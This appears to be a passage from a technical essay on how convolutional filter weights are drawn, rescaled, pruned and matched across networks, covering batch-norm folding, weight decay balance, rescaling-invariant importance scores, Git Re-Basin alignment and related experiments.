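If the whole layer shares one colour scale from −0.8 to 0.8, only A's first kernel shows a pattern. B's kernels span 5% of the colour range and look blank. With one scale per filter, both of B's kernels look as vivid as A's first, while A's second still looks blank. With one scale per kernel, all four look equally strong. A's second kernel may then show only noise, and the viewer can't tell that its weights are 40 times smaller than the first kernel's.

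Now suppose batch normalisation follows, and its factor γ/σ is 0.5 for A and 20 for B. Folding multiplies each filter's weights by this factor, so the largest weights in A's two kernels become 0.40 and 0.01, and the largest in each of B's kernels becomes 0.80. If the whole layer shares one colour scale, B now has the strongest colours, and A's first kernel is half as intense. If each filter has its own scale, its picture looks the same before and after folding, except that a negative γ swaps the colours for positive and negative weights.

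One scale per filter is therefore a sensible default where a ReLU or batch normalisation follows. It hides the filters' relative sizes, but the drawn weights alone don't determine those in such networks anyway. In a plain convolution–GELU block, the function fixes the size of each filter, and one scale per layer is better because it shows that size. One scale per kernel suits a study of shapes, but it hides the cross-ratios between kernels, which no rescaling can change.

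First-layer filters on colour images need particular care because people usually draw them as small colour pictures, with the three kernels as the red, green and blue channels. Suppose the red, green and blue weights at some pixel are 1, 1 and 0.1, and each is the largest weight in its kernel. The pixel looks yellowish if the kernels share a scale, but white if each kernel is scaled separately. Separate scaling can therefore make a filter that responds only weakly to blue seem to have no colour preference.

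Gavrikov and Keuper show 3×3 kernels from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, scaling each layer by its largest absolute weight. Many kernels in the deeper layers look blank, which they describe as increasing sparsity and also support with a count of near-zero kernels. But each convolution in this network has its own batch normalisation, so a single filter with large raw weights could make the rest of its layer look blank without influencing the output any more than the other filters do.

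### Where zero lies

Plotting software often gives the lowest weight the darkest colour and the highest weight the lightest. This hides any constant added to the whole kernel. These two kernels produce the same picture:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & 4 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 2 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first filter blurs the image and gives 16 on a uniform patch of brightness 1. The second compares the centre with the corners and gives −2 on the same patch. A colour scale centred on zero, such as blue for negative, white for zero and red for positive, makes the difference easy to see.

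In a DNA filter, any constant added to all four weights at a position is arbitrary, so the picture should hide it. Subtracting the mean at each position and then using a colour scale centred on zero does this. Scaling the colours from the lowest to the highest weight is worse, because it removes only one constant for the whole filter.

### Two drawings of the same eight kernels

Lindeberg and colleagues print their eight depthwise kernels twice, first as the earlier study had extracted them and then as prepared for comparison with idealised filters from the theory of image scale. The second drawing uses a blue–red scale with zero in white.

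For the second drawing, they rescaled Filters 1 to 6, which all resemble difference operators. They divided each by its response to a brightness ramp that rises by one unit per pixel in the filter's preferred direction, so that every filter now gives 1 on its ramp. Dividing the sum of each filter's absolute weights by the size of this response shows what happens to the filters' sizes:

| Filter | Sum of absolute weights, first drawing | Response to the ramp | Sum of absolute weights, second drawing |
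|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 1.556 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 2.56 | −1.380 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 2.73 | −1.091 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0.839 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 7.750 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 3.81 | 6.137 | 0.62 |

Filters 5 and 6 are the largest in the first drawing and the smallest in the second. They are wider than the others, so they compare pixels that are further apart, and a ramp changes more over that distance. Filter 4 goes from smallest to largest. The weights in filters 2 and 3 also change sign, because those filters' responses to the ramp were negative.

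Filters 7 and 8 look like blobs, and their base level differs between the two drawings. In the first drawing, the 49 weights of each filter sum to zero. For the second, Lindeberg and colleagues added about 0.0118 to every weight of Filter 7 and 0.0386 to every weight of Filter 8, choosing the constants that make each filter as compact as possible. The weights then sum to about 0.58 and 1.89, and dividing by these sums makes both filters respond with exactly 1 to a uniform patch of brightness 1. Filter 8 therefore gives zero response to uniform brightness in the first drawing but is a blur in the second.

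The zero sums are themselves a convention, because the search that produced the eight kernels forced the weights of each to sum to zero. We therefore can't conclude that the first drawing shows what the network does and the second distorts it. The search also replaced each trained kernel with a linear transformation of a candidate, so the size of a drawn kernel isn't the size of any trained kernel. Both drawings are good evidence about shape, but one has to look at the trained kernels to find out whether they respond to uniform brightness or how large they are relative to each other.

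### Standardised inputs

Most image networks don't receive raw pixel values. A preprocessing step subtracts a mean $m_c$ from each colour channel $c$ and divides by a standard deviation $s_c$. For the weights $w_c$ at one cell of a filter,

$$\sum_c w_c\,\frac{x_c - m_c}{s_c} = \sum_c \frac{w_c}{s_c}\,x_c - \sum_c \frac{w_c m_c}{s_c}.$$

The same filter has the weight $w_c/s_c$ on the raw input, and the bias absorbs the last sum, added up over all cells. Moving the standardisation into the first layer is a reparameterisation like folding batch normalisation, except that the standardisation acts on the filter's inputs instead of its output.

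Suppose two input channels have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.05, and each is divided by its standard deviation before a filter gives it a weight of 1. On the raw input, the weights are 5 and 20. If the filter's weights are 1 and −1 instead, the raw weights are 5 and −20. Raising both raw channels by 0.1 then changes the output by −1.5, even though the filter appears to ignore any change that the two channels share.

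Both versions are valid. A weight on the standardised input measures the effect of a typical variation in that channel, so it is useful for finding which channel drives the filter on this kind of data. A weight on the raw input measures the effect of one unit of brightness, which is more useful for working out how the filter responds to a particular image.

The choice hardly matters for ordinary photographs. The usual ImageNet standard deviations are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue, so the proportions between the colours change by about 2% at most. The change can be much larger for satellite or microscope images, whose channels may record different quantities.

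The conversion isn't exact at the borders if the convolution pads the image with zeros, because zero is the mean colour in the standardised image but black in the raw image. With a weight of 1 on red, each padded cell shifts the output by 0.485/0.229 ≈ 2.12, where 0.485 and 0.229 are the usual ImageNet mean and standard deviation for red. Padding the raw image with the mean colour avoids this error.

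### Kernels from deeper layers

A first-layer kernel acts on a colour, so its picture needs no explanation. A kernel from a deeper layer might link channel 57 of one layer to channel 112 of the next. If its left half is positive and its right half negative, then channel 112 responds when whatever channel 57 detects is on the left and not on the right. This isn't informative unless we know what the two channels detect, and the numbers 57 and 112 don't help because the order of channels is arbitrary.

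In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) supply the missing context with feature visualisation, which optimises an image until it strongly activates a given channel. They print these images for the input and output channels next to the kernel, and compare the images to variable names in a program that someone is trying to decipher. When a channel has several important inputs, they print the kernels side by side, each with its own label.

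Researchers can also make one image for each position in the filter, using all the input weights at that position. For a channel that responds to cars in InceptionV1, an image classifier, these images show car windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones. This gives a quick overview, but it fails when one position responds to several very different things.

A layer has far too many connections to draw them all, so Voss and colleagues generally draw only those with the largest weights. In a ReLU network, this choice depends on the scale of the input channels. Suppose a filter has weights of about 0.5 on one channel, whose values typically vary by 1, and about 0.2 on another, whose values typically vary by 10. The first channel has the larger weights, but it changes the output by only 0.5, while the second changes it by 2. In a hidden layer, multiplying each kernel by the standard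 deviation of its input channel, measured over the data, removes this dependence on scale, as standardising the pixels does in the first layer.

Another of their tools, *expanded weights*, removes some of the ambiguity by itself. Expanded weights are the product of the weights of adjacent layers, with the nonlinear steps left out or replaced by linear ones. If $W_{j,k}$ links channel $k$ to an intermediate channel $j$, and $V_{i,j}$ links $j$ to channel $i$, the expanded weight is $\sum_j V_{i,j}W_{j,k}$ for 1×1 kernels. Rescaling channel $j$ multiplies $W_{j,k}$ by a factor and divides $V_{i,j}$ by it, so the sum doesn't change, and neither does reordering the intermediate channels change it. Voss and colleagues use expanded weights mainly to skip bottleneck layers, whose few channels often respond to several unrelated things.

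However, leaving out the ReLU can hide the effect one is looking for. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals the absolute value of $x$, but its expanded weight is 1 − 1 = 0, as if the output didn't depend on $x$. Voss and colleagues found this problem in InceptionV1, where boundary detectors respond both to a change from coarse to fine texture and to the reverse, and the two cancel in the expanded weights.

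Labelling channels works only if each channel has a meaning that a picture can show. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* identifies superposition as a main obstacle to reading weights directly. A network in superposition represents more features than it has units, so a single unit helps represent several features, and its role depends on the context. Choosing a different colour scale or canonical form does not solve this problem.

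### Size as a sign of importance

Pruning means removing weights or whole filters that seem unimportant, usually to make a network smaller and faster. A simple rule is to remove those with the smallest norm, which can be their length or the sum of their absolute weights. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) traces the assumption behind this rule to regularised linear regression, where a large coefficient often indicates an informative variable, and argues that it doesn't always hold in convolutional networks.

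Ranking a layer's filters by size is unreliable because one can rescale each ReLU channel by its own factor without changing the network's function. The right choice of factors can put the nonzero filters in any order of size.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, tested how rescaling affects pruning. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and multiplied each channel between the two convolutions of a block by 1, 128 or 4,096, chosen at random, with compensating changes elsewhere so that the network still computed the same function. They then removed the smallest weights across the network, reset the rest to their values after five epochs of the original training, and retrained. Because of this reset, the rescaling could affect only which weights were removed. The unpruned network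 had an accuracy of 67.7%.

| Weights removed | Smallest weights, original network | Smallest weights, rescaled network | Smallest path-magnitude, either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| 20% | 69.0% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| 40% | 68.8% | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| 60% | 68.2% | 57.5% | 67.9% |
| 80% | 66.5% | 15.8% | 66.0% |

(Path-magnitude, in the last column, is a score that rescaling doesn't affect.)

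A count of ResNet-18's weights suggests why the accuracy collapses so late. If all eight blocks are rescaled, about 27% of the weights, all in the first convolution of a block, become 128 or 4,096 times larger. About 36%, all in the second convolution, become smaller by the same factors. These smaller weights act on the channels that the enlarged weights produce. Removing 20% of the weights disconnects roughly a third of the channels inside the blocks, which retraining can make up for. When only 20% of the weights are left, most of them probably belong to the enlarged group and produce channels that the second convolution no longer uses.

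The network computed the same function in both columns, so the size of a weight doesn't measure its importance to that function. Ordinary training wouldn't produce factors of 4,096, though, so the experiment doesn't show that pruning by size works badly on ordinary networks. On the original ResNet-18, pruning by size did about as well as the alternative.

Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, tested how rescaling affects the ranking of units by weight size. He rescaled the last hidden layer of two trained image networks by random factors between 0.01 and 100, and selected the more important half of the units before and after. He measured agreement by dividing the number of units in both selections by the number in at least one. Two random halves score about 1/3. Ranking by weight size scored 0.36 on a small convolutional network and 0.35 on a ResNet-56, so the two selections overlapped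 little more than two random halves would. Even with factors between 0.1 and 10, the scores were only 0.38 and 0.36.

Ranking the units by how much their activations vary was no better, with scores of 0.35 and 0.37. This ranking also depends on how each channel is scaled, because multiplying a channel by 10 multiplies its variance by 100.

The same problem affects measures of how flat the training loss is around a trained network, which some researchers use to explain why networks do well on new data. For this reason, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) scales its random changes to the weights by the norms of the filters.

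### How weight decay settles the sizes

Filter sizes in trained networks aren't completely arbitrary, because most people train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a ReLU channel has incoming weights of length 8, counting the bias, and outgoing weights of length 2. Their share of the penalty is 8² + 2² = 68. Rescaling by α changes it to

$$64\alpha^2 + \frac{4}{\alpha^2},$$

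which is smallest at α = 1/2. Both lengths are then 4, and the penalty is 16 + 16 = 32. In general, lengths of $n_1$ and $n_2$ both become $\sqrt{n_1n_2}$, and the penalty falls to $2n_1n_2$. Among all the equivalent settings, weight decay thus favours the equal-length form from the first section.

In a network with one hidden layer that has reached this form, ranking the filters by norm gives the same order as ranking them by $n_1n_2$, a product that rescaling doesn't change. So norms are more meaningful there than the examples of deliberate rescaling suggest. In deeper networks, the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so all the channels have to be balanced together.

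Whether training gets that far is a separate matter. Let $u$ be the incoming weights of a channel, including the bias, $v$ its outgoing weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss without the penalty. Since $\mathcal{L}(\alpha u, v/\alpha)$ is the same for every α, its derivative at α = 1 is zero:

$$u\cdot\nabla_u\mathcal{L} - v\cdot\nabla_v\mathcal{L} = 0.$$

Under gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $u$ changes at the rate $-\nabla_u\mathcal{L}$ and $v$ at the rate $-\nabla_v\mathcal{L}$. Therefore

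$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2\big) = -2\,u\cdot\nabla_u\mathcal{L} + 2\,v\cdot\nabla_v\mathcal{L} = 0.$$

This is a conservation law. Without weight decay, if a channel starts with lengths 8 and 2, the difference between their squares stays at 64 − 4 = 60 throughout training, whatever the data. The sizes of trained filters then partly reflect the random starting weights, as the constants in DNA filters do.

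If we add the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\lVert u\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2)$ to the loss, the difference shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. Gonon and colleagues trained with λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 30 epochs, or about 37,000 steps. In a plain ReLU network without normalisation, these settings would leave about 48% of the difference. Adding momentum of 0.9, a common way to speed up gradient descent, has roughly the effect of a learning rate ten times larger, and would leave less than 0.1%. Whether a network's filters are balanced therefore depends on how it was trained, and a few lines of code are enough to compare the incoming and outgoing lengths.

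Weight settings that compute the same function can also train differently, because rescaling changes the gradients. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) chooses the rescaling factors so that gradient descent comes closer to an idealised course that doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

### Why batch normalisation upsets the balance

When batch normalisation follows a convolution, the argument about balance no longer works, because the filter can shrink without any other weight having to grow. Reducing a filter's length from 8 to 4 and then to 0.4 lowers its share of the penalty from 64 to 16 and then to 0.16, while the function stays the same apart from the effect of ε. If we ignore that effect, shortening the filter always lowers the penalty, so the penalty doesn't select a representative. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*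 accordingly describes penalties on filter norms as incompatible with batch normalisation. It mentions fixing every filter's length at 1 as a possible remedy.

Filters don't shrink to nothing in practice, because the steps of gradient descent lengthen them. The loss doesn't depend on the length of the filter $w$, so the gradient $g$ is perpendicular to $w$. By Pythagoras, a step with learning rate η gives

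$$\lVert w - \eta g\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2 + \eta^2\lVert g\rVert^2.$$

Weight decay reduces the squared length by about $2\eta\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ per step. The two effects cancel when

$$\lVert w\rVert^2 = \frac{\eta\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The length at which a filter settles therefore depends on the learning rate, the weight decay strength and the size of the gradients, none of which measures how much the channel contributes to the output.

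A very small filter can still be a sign of a dead channel. If the ReLU after a channel always outputs zero, the filter receives no gradient, and weight decay shrinks it. Gavrikov and Keuper treat kernels whose nine weights are all close to zero as carrying no vital information. On average, such kernels make up 12% of a layer in their collection, and 9.9% of the layers consist mostly of them. This interpretation is right for dead channels but may be wrong for a live filter with small raw weights, because dividing by a small standard deviation restores its output to normal size. The folded weights distinguish the two cases better than the raw ones, but detecting a channel that is always negative before the ReLU requires checking its activations.

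Since the raw norm is unreliable, several pruning methods use the batch normalisation scale γ. *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes whole filters on this basis, on the grounds that a small γ scales a channel's output towards zero. The output actually approaches the constant β, but the next layer's bias can absorb its effect. The size of γ is a better guide than the filter's norm because it equals the channel's standard deviation before the ReLU, apart from the effect of ε.

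But γ isn't fixed either. A channel's γ and β can be multiplied by a positive factor without changing the function if the next convolution's weights for that channel are divided by the same factor. If that convolution has its own batch normalisation and all the channels share one factor, the weights don't need to change, because the normalisation removes the factor. *PruneNet* (2020) points out that a penalty on γ is then ineffective, since training can shrink every γ in the layer and the next normalisation restores the scale. It therefore starts from a trained network and applies the penalty with the convolution weights and the stored means and variances held fixed.

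### Scores that rescaling doesn't change

The unreliable scores look at only one side of a channel. Asiaee multiplies the variance of a unit's activation $a_j$ by the squared length of its outgoing weights $v_j$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\lVert v_j\rVert^2.$$

Replacing the unit with its average changes the next layer's sums by $(a_j - \bar a_j)\,v_j$, and the score is the mean squared length of this change. Multiplying the unit by $s$ and dividing $v_j$ by $s$ to compensate multiplies the variance of $a_j$ by $s^2$ and divides the squared length of $v_j$ by $s^2$, so the score stays the same. In his rescaling test, the score selected the same units every time. The formula fits the last layer of a classifier, where each activation is used once per class. A 3×3 convolution adds up contributions from neighbouring activations, which are usually correlated, so there it's safer to measure the channel's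 contribution to the next layer directly.

The path-magnitude score of Gonon and colleagues needs no data. To score a weight, they take every path from the network's input to its output that uses the weight, multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path, and add up the products. Rescaling a channel multiplies one weight on each path through it by α and the next by 1/α, so the products stay the same. The number of paths is very large, but a single pass with automatic differentiation computes the scores of all the weights. This took 32 milliseconds for ResNet-18, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for the weights' absolute values.

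Gonon and colleagues also examined Optimal Brain Damage, a 1989 method that estimates how much the loss would rise without a given weight. Its score is half the squared weight times the second derivative of the loss, and rescaling does not change this score if it is computed exactly. The quick estimate they tested, which uses a single random vector, does depend on the scale.

A score that is unaffected by rescaling isn't necessarily a good measure of importance. On the original ResNet-18, pruning by path-magnitude gave slightly lower accuracy than pruning by plain size at all five pruning levels, by at most half a percentage point. Asiaee also pruned the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer for images, with six methods and trained the pruned networks for ten more epochs. Their accuracy ranged from 84.50% to 85.30%, compared with 84.62% before pruning, and the best single result came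 from removing units at random. With only one run per setting, the order of the methods means little. But if random removal does as well as any rule, high accuracy after retraining isn't evidence that a rule has found the important units.

Tests without retraining are more informative. Asiaee removed half the units in the last hidden layer of the small convolutional network and replaced some of the remaining activations with those from other images. He then checked how often the reduced network chose the same class as the original under the same replacement. The two agreed 67.5% of the time when his score selected the units, 66.6% when activation variance did and 53.8% when the selection was random. After the strongest rescaling, his score's lead over activation variance grew from about one percentage point to 13.

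## Comparing the filters of two networks

Suppose someone trains the same architecture twice and wants to know whether both runs found the same filters. Subtracting one list of weights from the other doesn't answer this, because a network can lie far from a reordered and rescaled copy of itself. Here are two small ReLU networks, each with two filters and one output:

| | Filter 1 | Its next-layer weight | Filter 2 | Its next-layer weight |
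|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 2, −1) | 3 | (2, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Network B | (20, 0, 10) | 0.1 | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | 6 |

Network B is network A with its two filters swapped, one multiplied by 10 and the other halved. Both networks output 26 on the input (2, 3, 1), and they agree on every other input too. Yet the distance between their weights is 22.9, while A is only 4.6 from a network with all weights zero. Averaging the weights of A and B gives a network that outputs about 59 on (2, 3, 1).

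Filters that are a small distance apart can also behave differently. The filters (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are only 0.014 apart, but they respond to different pixels, and if batch normalisation follows, it scales up their small outputs.

### Matching filters step by step

To compare two networks, we first have to remove the differences that don't affect the function. For a network without residual connections, the procedure is as follows:

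1. Fold batch normalisation into the convolution before it, in both networks.
2. Put both networks into the same canonical form. With a ReLU, give every filter length 1, counting its bias as one more weight, and multiply the next layer's kernels for that channel by the old length. With a GELU, leave the lengths alone, because they affect the function.
3. Build a similarity matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the cosine of the angle between filter $i$ of the first network and filter $j$ of the second.
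4. Choose one entry from each row and each column so that their sum is as large as possible. This is the *assignment problem*.
5. Put the second network's filters and biases into the chosen order, and reorder the next layer's kernels for these channels in the same way. Check that the network's outputs haven't changed.
6. Go on to the next layer, whose input channels now correspond.

For A and B, the cosine is 1 between A's first filter and B's second, and between A's second and B's first. The other two cosines are 0.18. Swapping B's filters therefore raises the total cosine from 0.37 to 2. After step 5, the next-layer weights are 7.35 and 2.24 in both networks, and the distance between them is zero.

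In a network with ReLUs, folding fixes the sign of each filter. With tanh, a filter can still change sign, so step 3 should use the absolute value of the cosine, and step 5 should flip any filter whose cosine is negative. In a network with residual connections, all the layers that write to the same channels must use the same order, so step 4 should use the sum of their similarity matrices.

For DNA filters, step 2 must also include subtracting the mean of the four weights at each position. Without this correction, the three-position filter from the section on offsets and its centred version have a cosine similarity of only 0.43.

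Skipping the rescaling can produce a wrong assignment. Suppose one network has the filters (1, 0) and (3, 1), and the other has the corresponding filters (10, 0) and (3, 1), in the same order. If we score each pair by multiplying corresponding weights and adding the products, the correct pairing scores 10 + 10 = 20 and the crossed pairing scores 3 + 30 = 33. With cosines, the correct pairing scores 2 and the crossed pairing scores 1.90.

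Picking the most similar pair first can also go wrong. Take these similarities:

| | Filter 1 of the second network | Filter 2 of the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 of the first network | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Filter 2 of the first network | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Choosing the pair that scores 0.90 first leaves the remaining two filters with 0.10, for a total of 1.00, while the other pairing totals 1.65. With 128 filters there are 128! possible pairings, but standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all.

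### Weights or activations

The similarities can come from the weights or from the filters' outputs on a set of images. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) compared both approaches in *Git Re-Basin*. To match by activations, they run both networks on the same data and record each channel's values. For each layer, they then reorder the second network's channels so that their values are as close as possible to the first network's. Each layer is a separate assignment problem, because reordering the channels of other layers doesn't change the values in this one.

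Matching by weights needs no data, but the layers depend on each other. Write $W_\ell^A$ and $W_\ell^B$ for the weights of layer $\ell$ in the two networks, $P_\ell$ for the reordering of that layer's output channels, and $\langle X, Y\rangle$ for the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The aim is to maximise

$$\langle W_1^A,\, P_1W_1^B\rangle + \langle W_2^A,\, P_2W_2^BP_1^{\top}\rangle + \dots + \langle W_L^A,\, W_L^BP_{L-1}^{\top}\rangle.$$

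Each reordering appears in two terms, once for the filters that produce the channels and once for the kernels that take them as input, so the best order for one layer alone may not give the best total. Suppose a first layer with two filters scores 1.44 if we swap them and 1.40 if we don't. If the second layer can then reach only 0.6 with the swap, compared with 1.9 without it, the total is 2.04 with the swap and 3.3 without it.

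Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this joint problem is NP-hard once there are at least two hidden layers, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always finds the best answer. Their approximate method starts with the channels in their original order and visits the layers in random order. At each layer, it holds the others fixed and solves the ordinary assignment problem that remains. It repeats this until nothing changes, which takes seconds to a few minutes. No change to a single layer can improve the final solution, though changing two layers at once might.

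Layer-by-layer matching, as in the six steps above, uses only the weights that enter each channel, so it is a reasonable starting point for the joint method, which also uses the weights that leave each channel.

### How well the filters of trained networks match

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNet-style networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights, with nearly identical accuracies of 58.65% to 58.84%. For each pair of networks, they compared every channel in a layer of one with every channel in the same layer of the other, computing the correlation of their activations over all validation images and positions. Correlation suits ReLU networks because it stays the same when a channel is multiplied by a positive factor.

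Many channels had an almost perfect partner in the other network, but many others had none. The share of channels without a partner at a correlation above 0.5 was:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels without a partner | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Measuring similarity by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar results. In the first layer, seven of the eight best pairs stayed the same.

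Li and colleagues then asked whether a channel without a partner might correspond to several channels together. They predicted each channel of one network as a weighted sum of the other's channels, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 channels predicted a channel with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 channels gave an error of 0.392, almost as low as the 0.372 without the penalty. In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers couldn't explain why. So there is good evidence that the two networks represent similar things in different combinations, but only for the early layers.

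Ainsworth and colleagues instead judged a match by reordering the second network, moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, and measuring the loss along the way. The *barrier* is the highest loss on this line minus the average loss of the two endpoints. A barrier of zero means that mixing the paired filters in any proportion does not raise the loss above that average.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, matching reduced the barrier to zero. On ImageNet, it reduced the barrier by 67%. On CIFAR-10, networks of ordinary width kept a barrier, but it disappeared in ResNets with many more channels per layer. Matching by weights did about as well as matching by activations, although it uses no data. A third method, which searches for the order that gives the averaged network the lowest loss, did slightly better but required much more computation.

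Later work found that part of the barrier comes from the averaging rather than the matching. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) explains that averaging two imperfectly matched filters reduces the variance of their output. If two paired channels have variance 1 and correlation 0.5 before the ReLU, their average has variance 0.75. The REPAIR method restores each channel's statistics after averaging, so a barrier measured without it makes the match look worse than it is.

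Averaging two equivalent filters can also change the output if their scales differ. The filter (1, 2, −1) with next-layer weight 3 is equivalent to (10, 20, −10) with weight 0.3. Averaging them gives (5.5, 11, −5.5) and 1.65, which roughly triples the output. The two filters are perfectly correlated, so matching by correlation would pair them, but their scales must be equalised before they are averaged.

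Matching more than two networks is harder. Ainsworth and colleagues propose a method that repeatedly aligns one network with the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may be a poor network, because the others don't yet match each other. Its method instead merges the networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on.

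### Filters and their mirror images

Bökman and Kahl tested matching on networks for which a good match should exist. They flipped every kernel of a trained network from left to right, so that the flipped network treats an image as the original treats that image's mirror image. If the original gives the same answer for an image and its mirror image, as a classifier of animals and vehicles should, then both networks compute the same function.

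The flipped filters still don't match the originals one by one. Suppose a layer has the filters (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which detect a change from dark to light in opposite directions. Flipping turns each into the other, so subtracting filter 1 from flipped filter 1 gives a large difference. Swapping the two flipped filters reduces the difference to zero. In deeper layers, the filters' input channels have to be swapped too.

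The experiment used VGG11, a plain convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with 18 to 24 usable networks for each type of training. Bökman and Kahl matched each network to its flipped copy by activations, averaged the two and applied REPAIR. They measured the barrier as the loss of accuracy at the midpoint, as a share of the original networks' average accuracy:

| Type of network | Accuracy | Barrier to its own flipped copy | Barrier to a separately trained network |
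|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on images and their mirror images | 90.1% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Same, with a penalty for answering differently on mirror images | 89.2% | 0.19% | 3.7% |
| Built so that every channel has a mirrored partner | 89.9% | 0.09% | 6.6% |

With the penalty, nearly every first-layer filter was either symmetric or had a mirrored twin in the layer, and the barrier between the network and its flipped copy almost vanished. The method can therefore find a good match when one exists. This makes it less likely that bad assignments alone explain the barriers between separately trained networks, but it doesn't rule that out, because a filter with an exact twin is easier to pair than one with a rough counterpart.

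A wrong assignment can be harmless, as it was in the third type of network. The correct pairs there are known from the design, and activation matching missed some of them, mainly because the layers contained many filters whose weights were all nearly zero. These filters are interchangeable, so pairing them wrongly hardly affects the average.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 lost 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points of accuracy when averaged with its flipped copy, depending on the training recipe. Bökman and Kahl compare this with the 20-point loss that earlier work reported for averaging two separately trained ResNet-50s. Flipping doesn't preserve the function of these networks exactly, because some of their convolutions move two pixels at a time from the left edge and so don't visit mirrored positions on an image of even width. One network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6% after flipping. With images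 225 pixels wide instead of 224, a similar network scored 76.4% both before and after.

### Building networks with fewer symmetries

Another approach is to prevent the ambiguity before training. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim and colleagues set some of a network's weights to random constants that stay fixed during training. Each channel has its own pattern of fixed weights, which distinguishes it from the others. In convolutional networks, they fix either whole kernels or some of the cells in each filter. The constants have to be large enough to tell the channels apart, for example with a standard deviation of 1 where trained weights have about 0.03.

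They trained pairs of networks that shared the same fixed weights but had different random starting values elsewhere, then measured the increase in test loss at the midpoint between them:

| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary, aligned with Git Re-Basin | With fixed weights, not aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | −0.006 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 0.934 |
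| ResNet, eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 0.031 |

Averaging worked better for the networks with fixed weights, even without alignment, than for ordinary networks with alignment. A second design replaced the activation function with one that mixes the channels through a fixed random matrix. It helped less and left barriers of 2.521 and 1.492 in the two ResNets.

The results fit the idea that symmetries cause much of the barrier, but other explanations are possible. For example, the shared constants may lead both networks to similar solutions, or Git Re-Basin may fail to find the best order. Lim and colleagues mention both failed alignment and other properties of their networks as possibilities.

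They also found that two trained networks with fixed weights are often about as far apart as two ordinary ones. So the distance between the weights remains a poor measure of how similar two networks are, even when most of the symmetries are gone and averaging works. The raw weights do become more informative about a network's accuracy. When Lim and colleagues trained a simple network to predict a classifier's test accuracy from its list of weights, the predictions explained 33% of the variance for ordinary ResNets and 59% for those with fixed weights.

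This approach doesn't work for a network that is already trained. Martinelli and colleagues (2024) address that case in *Expand-and-Cluster*, which tries to recover a network's weights from its outputs. They train several "student" networks, each wider than the target, to imitate it. The extra width helps training succeed but leaves each student with spare units. They then cluster the students' incoming weight vectors, allowing for changes of scale or sign. Vectors that recur across students probably belong to the target, while those that appear in only one student are probably spare. Keeping one unit per cluster recovered the weights of trained networks, with less than 10% more units per layer than the targets had.

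This success suggests, but doesn't prove, that the function often determines the filters up to the known symmetries. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that Martinelli and colleagues don't establish that these symmetries account for every solution with zero error.

### Comparing activations instead

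People often respond to these difficulties by comparing activations instead of weights, which removes some of the ambiguity. Adding an offset to a DNA filter doesn't change the activations if the bias compensates, and rescaling a raw filter before batch normalisation doesn't change the normalised activations. But a rescaling that passes through a ReLU does change the activations, and only the next layer undoes it.

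How much this matters depends on the measure. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ be a table of activations with one row per input and one column per channel, after subtracting each column's mean, and let $K = XX^{\top}$. The entries of $K$ measure how similarly the layer responds to each pair of inputs. If $K'$ is the same table for another network, the linear form of CKA is

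$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K'\rangle}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert K'\rVert}.$$

CKA is 1 if the two tables are proportional. It therefore does not change if the channels are reordered, rotated into mixtures of one another or all multiplied by the same factor, or if a constant is added to any channel. It can change if each channel is multiplied by a different factor.

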